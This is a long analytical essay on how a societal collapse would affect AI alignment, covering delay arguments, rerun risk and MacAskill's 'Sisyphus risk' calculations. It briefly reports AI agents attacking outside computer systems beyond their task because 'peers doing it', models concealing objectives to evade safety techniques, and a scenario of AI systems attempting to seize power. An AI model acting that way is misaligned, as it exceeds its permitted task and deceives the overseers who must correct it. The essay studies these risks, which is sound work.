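# AI Alignment Strategies After a Societal Collapse

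## What a collapse would interrupt

Societal collapse is the breakdown, over years or decades, of much of the political and economic organisation a society depends on. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. People who plan for safe AI mostly assume that chip factories, power grids, companies and governments will keep working, while researchers of collapse mostly write about Rome, the Maya and other societies that had no computers. Few writers have asked directly what would happen to alignment if trade, electricity or government failed badly enough to stop AI progress, so any answer must rely heavily on inference from related evidence.

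### Collapse, crash, war and extinction

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a fast and significant loss of a society's social and political complexity. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) describes this complexity as specialised occupations, central control, the rule of law, trade, the flow of information between people and groups, and a single political unit that holds a large territory together. In a collapse, these decline or disappear. AI development depends on nearly all of them, so a collapse would disrupt it even if nobody attacked a data centre.

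Tainter's definition of collapse stresses speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead stresses persistence, describing a large and lasting decline in the capacities that sustain present-day global civilisation, with no numerical threshold. The working definition here draws on both. Societal collapse is a large, fairly rapid and lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity, often with loss of population. "Lasting" matters most for AI, because a week-long blackout would spoil a training run but leave the industry intact.

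Even a severe market crash does not meet this definition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* reports an estimate by Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that an AI crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion held by foreign investors. But the same article describes a central bank pumping cash into the financial system and a glut of three-year-old chips selling at steep discounts, so the central bank and the chip market would both still be functioning. AI research has already survived two such busts, the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s.

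War is harder to classify because some wars end in collapse, though most do not. Roman points out that a society has usually faced many invasions and rivalries before the one historians blame for its fall, and that the earlier ones tended to make it more complex. This report counts a war as a collapse only if trade, power or government stays broken for years afterwards.

Extinction is the most severe outcome, and collapse does not imply it. Human populations live in many places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting extinction must also explain how the survivors die. They use the broader term existential catastrophe, following the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, for any outcome that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's future potential. That covers extinction, a collapse from which recovery is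 impossible, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. By this definition, a collapse that people recover from after two centuries is not an existential catastrophe, however many it killed. The deaths and suffering would still be a grave harm, whatever happened to AI afterwards.

### Three reference cases

The literature has no standard scale for grading collapses by their effect on AI. The three cases below are this report's own scale, and the borders between them are a matter of judgement.

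The mildest kind of collapse is a supply shock, in which new advanced chips become scarce or unavailable for years while governments and power grids keep working. A laboratory might still be using chips it bought four years earlier, and its staff would regularly argue over which experiments should get the machines that still work.

In a regional breakdown, power, trade and government fail for years in some major AI-producing regions but not everywhere. For example, a large data centre shuts down, and its engineers leave to find work and safety elsewhere. A hospital on another continent keeps using an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, but its staff cannot reach the people who made it.

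In a deep collapse, the most severe case, industry and most national governments fail worldwide, and recovery takes generations. A girl in a farming town learns to read from old printed books and knows the data centre as the big building where people go to strip copper.

The cases differ in how much hardware survives and who is left to make decisions. A supply shock would leave the same companies and regulators in place with fewer chips. Those companies would no longer exist after a deep collapse, so any advanced AI built later would be built by someone else.

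### What it takes to make a model and keep it running

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developers first gather and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, software then runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the patterns in the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a panel of experts, this step takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

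The result is a model that is not yet fit for most uses. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others. This takes less computing than pre-training but far more human labour, though machine-made training data is reducing that need. Developers then combine the model with filters, web access and other software, and either serve it from their own data centres or release the weights. After release, they monitor how it behaves and keep adjusting it, so they do not have to repeat pre-training each time the world changes.

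A collapse would disrupt some of these steps more than others. A chip shortage would hit pre-training hardest, while a loss of skilled people would hit post-training, where developers do much of their alignment work. Distillation, a cheap technique in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", could spread capabilities even if the frontier stopped advancing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one student for about $10,000, excluding the cost of pre-training. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier, but plenty of teachers would remain after a supply shock.

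Each use of a finished model also takes chips and electricity, and models that reason at length before answering take more of both. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meta's planned Hyperion data centre in Louisiana would draw twice as much electricity as the city of New Orleans, and an Amazon campus in Indiana would draw as much as half the homes in the state. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University writes in the Bulletin that chips lose their economic value within a few years because better ones appear, and that AI workloads also wear them out physically. After a supply shock, chips would no longer lose value to better ones, and old chips might become precious, but they would still wear out.

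Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed papers in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes from that filing both the figure in its title and the company's plan to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. On either figure, this one developer's plans depend on years of working credit markets, construction firms and chip deliveries.

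### Alignment and the plans for it

Misalignment, the failure that alignment work tries to prevent, has already occurred. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, into an incident in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

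Plans for preventing this sort of thing, and much worse, fall into a few families.

- Developers train models to behave well, by rewarding the outputs that people prefer or by grading outputs against written principles, and hope that the good behaviour carries over to new situations.
- People and automated monitors watch models in use, inspecting requests, outputs, actions and sometimes the model's internal activity, so that they can block or report what looks dangerous.
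- Companies adopt safety frameworks, which set out in advance what tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable.
- Researchers use AI to do alignment research, on the theory that people working alone will not keep up.
- Governments limit or pause the most dangerous development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about extinction from AI, wants it stopped altogether until someone has solved alignment.

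Developers increasingly use several layers of safeguards, so that no single failure is fatal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, calls this defence in depth, a term from engineering. It works best when the layers fail independently. A collapse could disable several at once, because the training, the monitoring and the company's framework all depend on the same staff, offices and power supply. Each family of strategies also depends on a continuity assumption, seldom stated by its supporters, that a given company, state, supply chain or group of experts will keep working.

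How much a collapse would destroy depends partly on whether alignment can be solved once or must be maintained continually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position implies that alignment has a solution, which people might store as knowledge. Großmann disagrees. He argues that human values shift, partly under the influence of AI itself, and that no general test can certify a complex system for every situation it may meet. Safety would then require continual adjustment and would lapse when the people doing that work leave. Some of Großmann's evidence concerns worst cases, and he grants that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. But present practice, with its monitoring and repeated updates, looks much more like continual maintenance than a solution that could be stored.

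### Before and after

What a collapse would interrupt depends largely on when it happens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single event, and the main example is the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. In this account, humanity takes that step once, and either an existential catastrophe follows or an aligned superintelligence removes the remaining dangers and total risk stops rising.

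A collapse before very capable AI exists would postpone its development. The people who eventually built it would be making the first attempt to align it, with whatever alignment research had survived. A later collapse could undo a success. If developers had built and aligned very capable systems, and war or plague then took away the chips, the power and the people, those systems would stop. A later civilisation that rebuilt the technology would have to align it again. A superintelligence able to remove all other dangers, and authorised to use its powers everywhere, would be unlikely to let this happen. It is less clear that earlier systems could prevent it, since they may be very capable but still have patchy reach.

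At the end of 2026, AI does not yet improve AI in a closed loop, though that point may not be far off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes models that write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of the business plan, which implies that the company has not done it yet. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, but Mowshowitz thinks this one plays the danger down.

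A collapse in the next year or two would interrupt alignment work before it is finished. Capable agents are already in wide use, open-weight models are on private machines around the world, and developers do not fully trust their own alignment methods.

### Three views

Some people think a collapse would give alignment research more time. A 2022 forum post, *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, suggests that a collapse before the decisive advances in AI might delay capabilities research for decades or centuries while basic alignment theory continued in prepared refuges. Others think survivors would not gain time, but would rebuild and face the same danger again, possibly knowing less about it than people do now. A third view is that advanced AI, once it exists, would prevent a collapse or keep operating through one, which would make the other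 two views irrelevant.

The first two views disagree about how rerun risk compares with first-run risk. First-run risk is the chance that the first attempt to build very capable AI ends in existential catastrophe, and rerun risk is the same chance for a civilisation that builds it after recovering from a collapse. If rerun risk is lower, the collapse helped alignment despite the terrible harm it did; otherwise it made no difference or made matters worse. The comparison depends on how far societies fall and how long they take to recover, whether alignment theory can advance without frontier models to test it on, and whether the knowledge of how to build AI lasts longer than the knowledge of how to make it safe. The third view depends on whether AI systems could keep their own power stations and chip supply going without the people who now do so.

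## The view that collapse would give alignment more time

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, while some alignment theory takes only a few people, some books and a lot of uninterrupted time. A collapse could therefore stop frontier training but let this theoretical work go on, perhaps for decades. By the time anyone could build very capable AI again, people might know how to align it.

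A reader's 2022 comment beneath *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* makes this argument most bluntly. The commenter thinks that a nuclear war or severe pandemic that halted economic progress for a few decades "may be one of the few remaining scenarios" in which people could expect to survive advanced AI. AI work needs much more capital than alignment work, so a poorer world would have to cut back more on AI work. A smaller population would also run fewer AI projects, with less pressure to race. The comment assumes the very bleak outlook that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, had recently set out.

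Yudkowsky (2013) made a related argument about a much milder setback. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* suggested that slow growth might be good news for "friendly AI", his name for AI with safe and stable goals. He expected safety work to be largely serial, with each insight depending on earlier ones, so adding researchers would speed it up only to a limited extent. He expected ordinary AI work to split more easily among many teams and gain more from raw computing power. On these assumptions, a boom speeds up AI more than safety work, and a long slump slows AI more.

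Yudkowsky's slow-growing world still has salaries and universities, but after a collapse, a researcher who has to grow her own food would get little serial thinking done. The difference between the two kinds of work has also narrowed since 2013, because much alignment work now needs real models to train and test. A loss of chips would therefore hurt it as well. The delay argument applies best to the alignment work closest to pure mathematics.

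None of these writers hopes for a collapse. The 2022 post says it is obviously best if as many people as possible survive, and recommends supporting the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for food supply after catastrophes. The commenter calls part of the argument morbid, but another reader still asked why people shouldn't worry that the commenter would try to cause such a shock.

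*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short forum question, describes a similar case in which engineered diseases bring down many nation-states this decade and set AI back by many decades, but humanity survives. It asks whether this would have averted a far greater catastrophe or only delayed it by a century or so. The post doesn't take a side, and nobody replied to it.

### What a year of delay is worth

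Stephen McAleese tried to quantify how delaying superintelligence affects existential risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, the 2022 paper on state risks and step risks. Delay lets more state risk build up, but it also gives people time to make the transition to superintelligence safer. It lowers total risk if it reduces step risk by more than it adds in state risk.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take roughly fifty years to solve. For the state risks, he uses estimates by Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for all natural hazards together.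 With a few similar risks, these add up to about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the yearly reduction McAleese assumes from research. He writes that if state risks were the only other danger, people could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

However, there are other step risks, and they are much larger. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics and other dangerous future technologies carry a combined risk of about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people through those transitions, which is a reason to build it before the other technologies arrive. McAleese concludes that an extra year of delay might still lower total risk but that a delay of hundreds of years probably would not.

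A collapse would have one advantage over the delay McAleese had in mind. It would stop work on synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI, so it would also postpone most of those other step risks. Survivors would face them later, probably at about the same time as AI.

However, McAleese's estimate of a point a year assumes a working research field. He expects progress to hold up partly because the number of researchers is growing, and partly because their work becomes more relevant as the first superintelligence gets closer and they can tell what kind of system it will be. After a deep collapse, neither would be true. He admits that his numbers are very uncertain, and a margin of 300 to 1 leaves plenty of room for error. But if nobody does alignment research during the delay, the step risk stays the same, however long the delay lasts.

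### When delay would lower existential risk

McAleese compares earlier and later AI in a civilisation that continues, so he does not need a term for the chance that civilisation never recovers. That term matters a great deal after a collapse. The condition below is simple arithmetic and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

Call first-run risk p1 and rerun risk p2, and let u be the chance that a collapsed civilisation never recovers. Since a permanent failure to recover counts as an existential catastrophe too, things can go permanently wrong in two ways after a collapse. Civilisation fails to recover, with probability u, or it recovers and the second attempt at advanced AI ends in catastrophe, with probability (1 − u) × p2. A collapse before advanced AI lowers existential risk only if

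u + (1 − u) × p2 < p1

which is the same as

p2 < (p1 − u) / (1 − u).

Suppose that p1 is 17% and u is 5%. The 17% is roughly Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk from all causes this century, used here as a stand-in for first-run risk. Then p2 must be below 0.12 / 0.95, or about 12.6%. The second attempt would have to be about a quarter safer than the first just to offset the chance that it never happens.

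The table gives the level below which p2 would have to fall for other values.

| First-run risk (p1) | u = 1% | u = 5% | u = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | impossible | impossible |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | impossible |
| 17% | 16.2% | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

If u, the chance of never recovering, is as large as first-run risk, no improvement in the safety of the second attempt can make up for it. Someone who puts first-run risk at 10% and u at 5% would have to believe that the survivors of a collapse, or their descendants, would cut the danger nearly in half. Someone who puts first-run risk at 50%, with the same u, would need the second attempt to be only slightly safer. This helps explain why the argument appeals to people who expect the first attempt to fail.

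At McAleese's rate, the 4.4-point drop from 17% to 12.6% would take roughly four to five years of alignment research at full strength. A surviving community with a hundredth of that output would need more than 400 years. Even this estimate assumes that the community starts with everything researchers know today and that nothing else about the world has become more dangerous.

The condition is easiest to meet in a supply shock, because u is close to zero and alignment researchers keep their jobs, so almost any gain in safety is enough. A deep collapse has the highest u and the fewest people doing research, so the extra centuries may be worth very little. The condition also measures only existential risk. It leaves out everyone who dies in the collapse, so meeting it would not make the collapse a good thing.

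### Who would make the second attempt

The risk from developing AI a second time depends heavily on what sort of society builds it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik argues that catastrophes make war more likely, and that war would lead states to build whatever AI they could get working first instead of building it carefully.

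Tomasik's evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people because the United States was at war. The Cold War produced several more arsenals, India built its bomb after conflict with China, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Tomasik says war speeds up technology, makes governments more willing to take risks with it and makes cooperation harder. His examples are few and all involve one kind of weapon. He also expected governments to build or control advanced AI, whereas companies have led so far. But a country that had just been through a collapse might well put its remaining chips under military control.

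Tomasik also thinks that technology is more inevitable than democracy, because rivalry forces societies to develop technology but not to become democratic. If so, a recovering world might regain the ability to build AI well before it regained institutions that could restrain anyone from doing so. He compares a severe catastrophe to rolling the dice again on how society develops, at a time when the world is unusually peaceful by historical standards. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemics, has a similar worry that a severe enough catastrophe might change civilisation's long-term path for the worse, and has given this as a major reason for its interest in global catastrophes. McAleese argues that people suffering from poverty may be desperate enough to try anything, and that it would be hard to persuade them to go slowly with a technology that promised relief.

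However, shared danger can bring enemies together. Tomasik mentions a 1954 experiment in which two hostile groups of campers began to cooperate once they had a common problem to solve, and governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. Tomasik thinks the opposite tendency is usually stronger, since wars leave grievances that lead to more wars. But his argument seems most convincing for a regional breakdown, in which the surviving powers still have chips and reasons to fear each other. If recovery took three centuries, the old quarrels might be gone, though new ones would probably have replaced them.

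Tomasik also considers the delay argument and finds the overall effect very unclear. Slower technological progress leaves more time to think about each new danger, but prosperity lets more people think about such questions and makes them less hostile to one another. He adds that even if catastrophes were good for the far future, nobody should support them, because so many people care deeply about preventing the harm they do. In a 2015 note he became less confident that preventing catastrophes serves his main goal of reducing suffering, since some could end in extinction and he fears that a spacefaring future would contain a great deal of suffering. That change concerns how he values the outcomes and does not affect his claim that war encourages reckless races.

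Successors would also know from the start that advanced AI is possible, which the first developers had to find out. A recovering society with good records would know that large models could write software and do research, and roughly how they had been trained. It could skip many dead ends and invest earlier, and so could its rivals. The later nuclear powers had a similar advantage because they already knew that a bomb would work. This knowledge would shorten the delay and strengthen the incentive to race.

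The same records might make people more careful. A government that read about AI agents attacking outside computer systems, or about a company warning its investors of human extinction, might write rules before anyone built a data centre. The first developers had no such history to learn from. Nobody knows whether their successors would pay more attention to AI's promise or to the warnings, but so far people have invested far more money in pursuing the promise than in acting on the warnings.

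### A pause that nobody planned

Work on deliberate pauses assumes that someone is in charge of the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if they consider only the interests of those alive now. Superintelligence might prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day, so people it could have saved would die during a delay. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation.

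In his simplest model of timing, people face a yearly death rate m0 of 1/40 before the launch and a much lower rate m1 of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. The best time to wait is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50% that shrinks by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years.

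Bostrom does not apply this calculation to a collapse, but it can be extended to one. A collapse would raise the death rate and slow safety research, so people alive at the time would be more likely to die during a delay and would gain less safety from it. If the death rate doubled and the risk shrank by only 5% each year, the best wait would fall from nine years to about six months.

People who favor delay for the sake of future generations will not find this very persuasive. Bostrom notes that earlier work, including his own from 2003, counted all possible future people and found that even very long delays could be worth it if they lowered existential risk. His model and the break-even condition apply to different questions, so a delay could be terrible for people alive today and still improve the odds for their descendants.

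Bostrom also expects safety research to move at a moderate pace until the full system exists. Once researchers can study it, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress before it slows down. This is an assumption of his model, but it is plausible and fits McAleese's point that research becomes more relevant as the real system gets closer. It implies that a pause does the most good late in AI development. A deep collapse before advanced AI would come too early, and would also take away the weaker models that researchers study in the meantime.

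A late supply shock, by contrast, might leave a company with a very capable model but without the chips to train the next one. Its researchers could spend several years studying that model without also having to work on a successor. Of the disruptions considered here, this comes closest to the kind of pause Bostrom favours.

He also lists ways a deliberate pause could backfire. Several of them arise from the politics of asking for one. People who call for a pause may lose credibility when no disaster follows, governments may write rules that produce paperwork and little safety, and countries may cheat on a treaty or build an oppressive system to enforce it. These problems would not apply to an unplanned stop, such as one caused by a loss of chip supplies, because it would not depend on a treaty or a political campaign.

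Other items on the list would also apply to a collapse, and some would get worse. AI development could shift to less careful actors if a regional breakdown hits the more cautious developers. Bostrom worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI towards military uses, and a government short of chips might well give its armed forces priority. He also mentions that recession can make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, and a collapse would cause much more hardship. The possibility that a temporary pause becomes permanent corresponds to u.

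An overhang is a build-up of unused means for making AI more powerful. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause in training frontier models, capability may jump suddenly when the pause ends. In a supply shock, researchers could keep improving algorithms on their old chips, and the jump would come when new chips arrived. McAleese adds that cheap, plentiful hardware would let small teams join in, some of which couldn't afford safety staff. A deep collapse would leave no stock of working chips, but written algorithms might survive. A society that rebuilt its computers could then move from simple models to dangerous ones much faster than the first developers did.

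Under Bostrom's preferred policy, the length of the wait depends on test results. Developers launch the system if the results are good enough and keep working on it if they are not. After a collapse, AI development would resume once people had the power, money and factories for it, whether or not anyone had made progress on alignment.

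## The view that collapse would make humanity face the same danger again

A collapse before advanced AI was built would at least postpone the danger, but a collapse that destroyed AI systems people had already aligned would bring it back. A civilisation that had already survived the danger would gain nothing from extra time, and its descendants would have to survive the same danger again.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument in *Rerunning the Time of Perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The title refers to a hypothesis that Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes, in which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. MacAskill thinks humanity might have to get through such a period more than once, whereas people who accept the hypothesis tend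 to assume that it will either get through once or fail once.

He published the post as a work in progress. He went from the basic idea to a draft in about a day, with very heavy use of AI, and asked forum readers for the comments he would normally collect in private. Some of those comments weaken his conclusions, and he accepted a few of them.

### Setbacks after advanced AI

MacAskill defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technological level it had at least 100 years earlier. Sisyphus risk is the extra existential risk from the possibility of such setbacks. The name refers to the Greek myth of Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder uphill forever, though MacAskill does not expect setbacks to continue indefinitely.

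The idea changes how MacAskill weighs disasters that stop short of extinction. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he argued that such disasters were unlikely to prevent civilisation from recovering. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million, he would put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%. On the usual view, such a disaster would be dreadful for the people alive then but would matter much less to the long-run future than extinction. That no longer follows if the survivors' descendants have to align advanced AI again.

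He describes four ways a setback could happen. One is an engineered pandemic, which AI might make easier to cause before societies had learned to protect themselves. Remote islanders, submarine crews and people with rare genetic resistance would probably survive even a severe one, so he thinks mass death and social collapse are more likely than extinction. A second is nuclear war, perhaps after an AI-driven arms race had enlarged the arsenals. It would also leave survivors, especially in New Zealand and parts of South America. In a third, a group of AI systems tries to seize power and fails, wrecking infrastructure.

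In the remaining route, a popular movement bans advanced AI altogether after some frightening close calls, while birth rates keep falling. Industries close and skills die out over centuries, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in societies that can't make advanced chips. MacAskill calls this route more speculative than the others. A commenter named Simon doubts the population decline, because groups that have more children would gradually replace groups that have fewer. The decline is too slow to count as a societal collapse in the sense used here, though it could destroy just as much technology.

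### The arithmetic of a second run

In MacAskill's simplest model, humanity faces first-run risk p. If it survives, there is a chance q that a catastrophic setback follows. Civilisation then recovers and makes a second attempt, which for now carries the same risk p. Existential catastrophe can happen in the first run, with probability p. It can also happen in the second, but only if humanity survives the first run, suffers a setback and then fails. The total is

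p + (1 − p) × q × p.

MacAskill uses Ord's estimate of about 17% for first-run risk and supposes that q is 10%. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises total risk from 17% to about 18.4%.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and Sisyphus risk is proportional to it. Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, thinks it may be much too high, since AI systems and robots do not catch diseases or depend on farms. But the model also treats recovery as certain. If u, the chance that civilisation never recovers, were 5%, as in the break-even example, the extra risk would rise from 1.4 percentage points to about 1.8.

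Either figure is small beside the uncertainty in the original 17%. Sisyphus risk matters more for comparing dangers. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war breaks out after advanced AI and causes a catastrophic setback, and a 10% risk in the rerun. That adds 0.5 percentage points to Ord's direct estimate of 0.1%, bringing nuclear war's total contribution to about 0.6%, six times the direct figure. Most of nuclear war's long-run importance would then come from wars that humanity survives.

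### More than one setback

The second run could also end in a setback, and so could the third. Let E be the chance that existential catastrophe happens eventually, counting every run. In each run, catastrophe happens with probability p, and a setback happens with probability (1 − p)q. After a setback, civilisation is back where it started and faces E again. So

E = p + (1 − p)q × E.

Moving the terms with E to one side gives

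E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

With p at 17% and q at 10%, E is 0.17 / 0.917, or about 18.5%. This is just slightly above the 18.4% for a single setback, because a third run happens only if civilisation survives two runs and is set back both times. With these values, civilisation would go through about 1.09 runs on average. But if q were 50%, E would be about 29%, and as q approaches 100%, eventual catastrophe becomes almost certain, however safe each run is.

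MacAskill then asks whether it is better to reduce p or q. A small cut in p lowers E in proportion to 1 − q, and a cut of the same size in q lowers E in proportion to p(1 − p). Cutting q therefore does more good only if

p(1 − p) > 1 − q.

The left side is never more than a quarter, so q would have to be above 75% even in the case most favourable to preventing setbacks, when p is 50%. With p at 17%, q would have to be above about 86%. With p still at 17% and q at only 10%, taking one point off p does as much good as taking about six points off q. This is because p applies in every run, whereas q matters only by creating more runs.

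Preventing setbacks might still be the better use of money if it is much cheaper. MacAskill calculates when cutting q by one percentage point is worth at least a tenth as much as cutting p by one point. If p is 5%, q has to be above roughly 53%. If p is 10%, q only has to be about 10%, and once p is above about 11%, any value of q is enough. So people who think the first run is fairly dangerous have more reason to care about setbacks than people who think it is safe, at least until p passes 50%.

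One commenter wondered whether percentage points are the right unit, since doubling the effort on alignment might remove the same fraction of the risk, however large the risk is. Starting from 17% and 10%, halving p would lower E by about 9.2 points, while halving q would lower it by only 0.8. But proportional cuts to p and q become equally valuable when q reaches about 55%, compared with 86% when cuts are measured in percentage points.

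### Whether the second attempt would be more dangerous

The calculation so far has used the same risk for the rerun as for the first run. If the rerun carries a different risk, p2, the extra term becomes (1 − p1) × q × p2. MacAskill expects p2 to be higher because survivors might have worse governments and fewer natural resources, and might inherit dangerous technologies without the safety culture that went with them. In his example, first-run risk from AI is 5%, rerun risk is 20% and q is 10%. Sisyphus risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1.9 percentage points, nearly two-fifths of the first-run risk.

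His general reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. He believes present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If so, another society chosen more or less at random would probably do worse.

However, the evidence for "unusually well" is indirect, because there are no other civilisations to compare with this one. Brian Tomasik's argument that catastrophes lead to war, and war to hasty development, supports MacAskill's view, but MacAskill grants that a catastrophe could also serve as a warning and lead survivors to build more cautious institutions. The risk depends heavily on which knowledge survives, and he expects most knowledge of alignment to be lost unless people make a special effort to preserve it. A rerun risk above 17% seems plausible, but a fourfold increase from 5% to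 20% is an illustration with no evidence behind it.

Even if p2 were low, a setback after success would add existential risk. The break-even condition no longer applies, because the comparison is now with a civilisation that has already passed through the danger. In the earlier example, a rerun risk of 5% would cut Sisyphus risk to about 0.4 points.

### Chance and uncertainty about alignment

Simon's most important comment is about what people would learn from a first success. He compares a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, where nobody knows which. Before the first toss, the odds of heads are the same for both. If each coin then lands heads, the fair coin still has an even chance of tails on the next toss, but the other coin must have two heads and will never land tails.

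Attempts to align very capable AI might all turn out the same way. Perhaps anyone with enough data can do it by brute force, or perhaps nobody can, and people do not know which is true. If one civilisation succeeds, it learns that alignment is possible, and a later civilisation could do it again. Even if the first attempt seemed seriously risky beforehand, repeating it would then carry almost no risk.

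In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord calls this a key point and adds that most cases lie between the two coins. People may give some credence to the true risk of each run being low, medium or high. A success then makes the lower values more likely without proving any of them.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the forum discussion. Suppose that the true risk of each run is either 30% or 4%, with equal credence in the two. The average is 17%, as before. Humanity would survive the first run with probability 70% if the true risk is 30%, and with probability 96% if it is 4%. After one success, the credence in the higher risk falls to

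(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.96) = 0.35 / 0.83,

or about 42%. The credence in the lower risk rises to 58%. Rerun risk is therefore 0.42 × 30% + 0.58 × 4%, or about 15%. With q at 10%, Sisyphus risk is 1.24 points in place of 1.41.

The same calculation works for any spread of beliefs. If V is the variance of the possible true risks, meaning their average squared distance from p, then

Sisyphus risk = q × [p(1 − p) − V].

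In the example, both values are 13 percentage points from 17%, so V is 0.13², or 0.0169. The more uncertain people are about the true risk, the less risk a rerun adds. Every row below uses a first-run risk of 17% and a q of 10%.

| Beliefs about the true risk of each run | Rerun risk after one success | Sisyphus risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 17% | 17% | 1.41 points |
| 30% or 4%, equally likely | 15.0% | 1.24 points |
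| 81% (one chance in five) or 1% (four in five) | 4.7% | 0.39 points |
| 100% (17 chances in 100) or 0% (83 in 100) | 0% | 0 |

A moderate spread changes the result by about an eighth. The objection is decisive only for people who think alignment is either very easy or almost impossible. Some people hold views close to this, and they should think Sisyphus risk from AI is small.

A similar distinction appears in work on estimating AI risk. Grossi (2025) separates risk from uncertainty in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a model that treats humanity's protections as a series of layers. Grossi argues that the total risk depends on how the layers relate to one another, and warns about the limits of "linear" models. MacAskill's basic formula has the same limitation, since it multiplies the chances of two runs as though people could learn nothing about one from the outcome of the other.

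Another commenter, Peter Salib, adds a reason to expect that success would repeat. A recovering civilisation might rediscover its predecessors' alignment methods even if they had been lost. Some current methods, such as those based on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its outputs), are closely related to the methods that make AI capable. If methods like these turn out to be enough, anyone who learned to build very capable AI would probably also learn to align it.

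But one success would show only that a particular society managed to align its systems under particular conditions. A rerun would involve the same technical facts but different builders, different governments and a different amount of pressure to hurry. In the example with 30% and 4%, worse conditions would need to raise rerun risk by only about 14% to cancel what was gained from knowing about the first success. And if Großmann is right that alignment needs continual adjustment, a society that had kept its systems safe for ten years would have weaker evidence than one that had solved the problem outright.

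MacAskill accepted that alignment risk should be lower in a rerun than in the first run for this reason, but replied that the same reasoning also reduces the value of alignment work today. If AI takeover is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and nobody can change that, he argued, neither case should guide action. Arepo, in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, objected that a world where takeover is very unlikely still matters, because other global catastrophes would then be the main threats to a good future.

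Arepo's objection seems right for anyone choosing between causes. Even if alignment were certain to succeed every time, a rerun would expose people to engineered pandemics again, and MacAskill thinks that biological risk is more like the fair coin. Ord's 17% includes a risk of about 3.3% from such pandemics. Surviving one period without a catastrophic pandemic is some evidence of how well a society prevents them, but much of the danger depends on accidents and individual decisions.

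### How large a setback has to be

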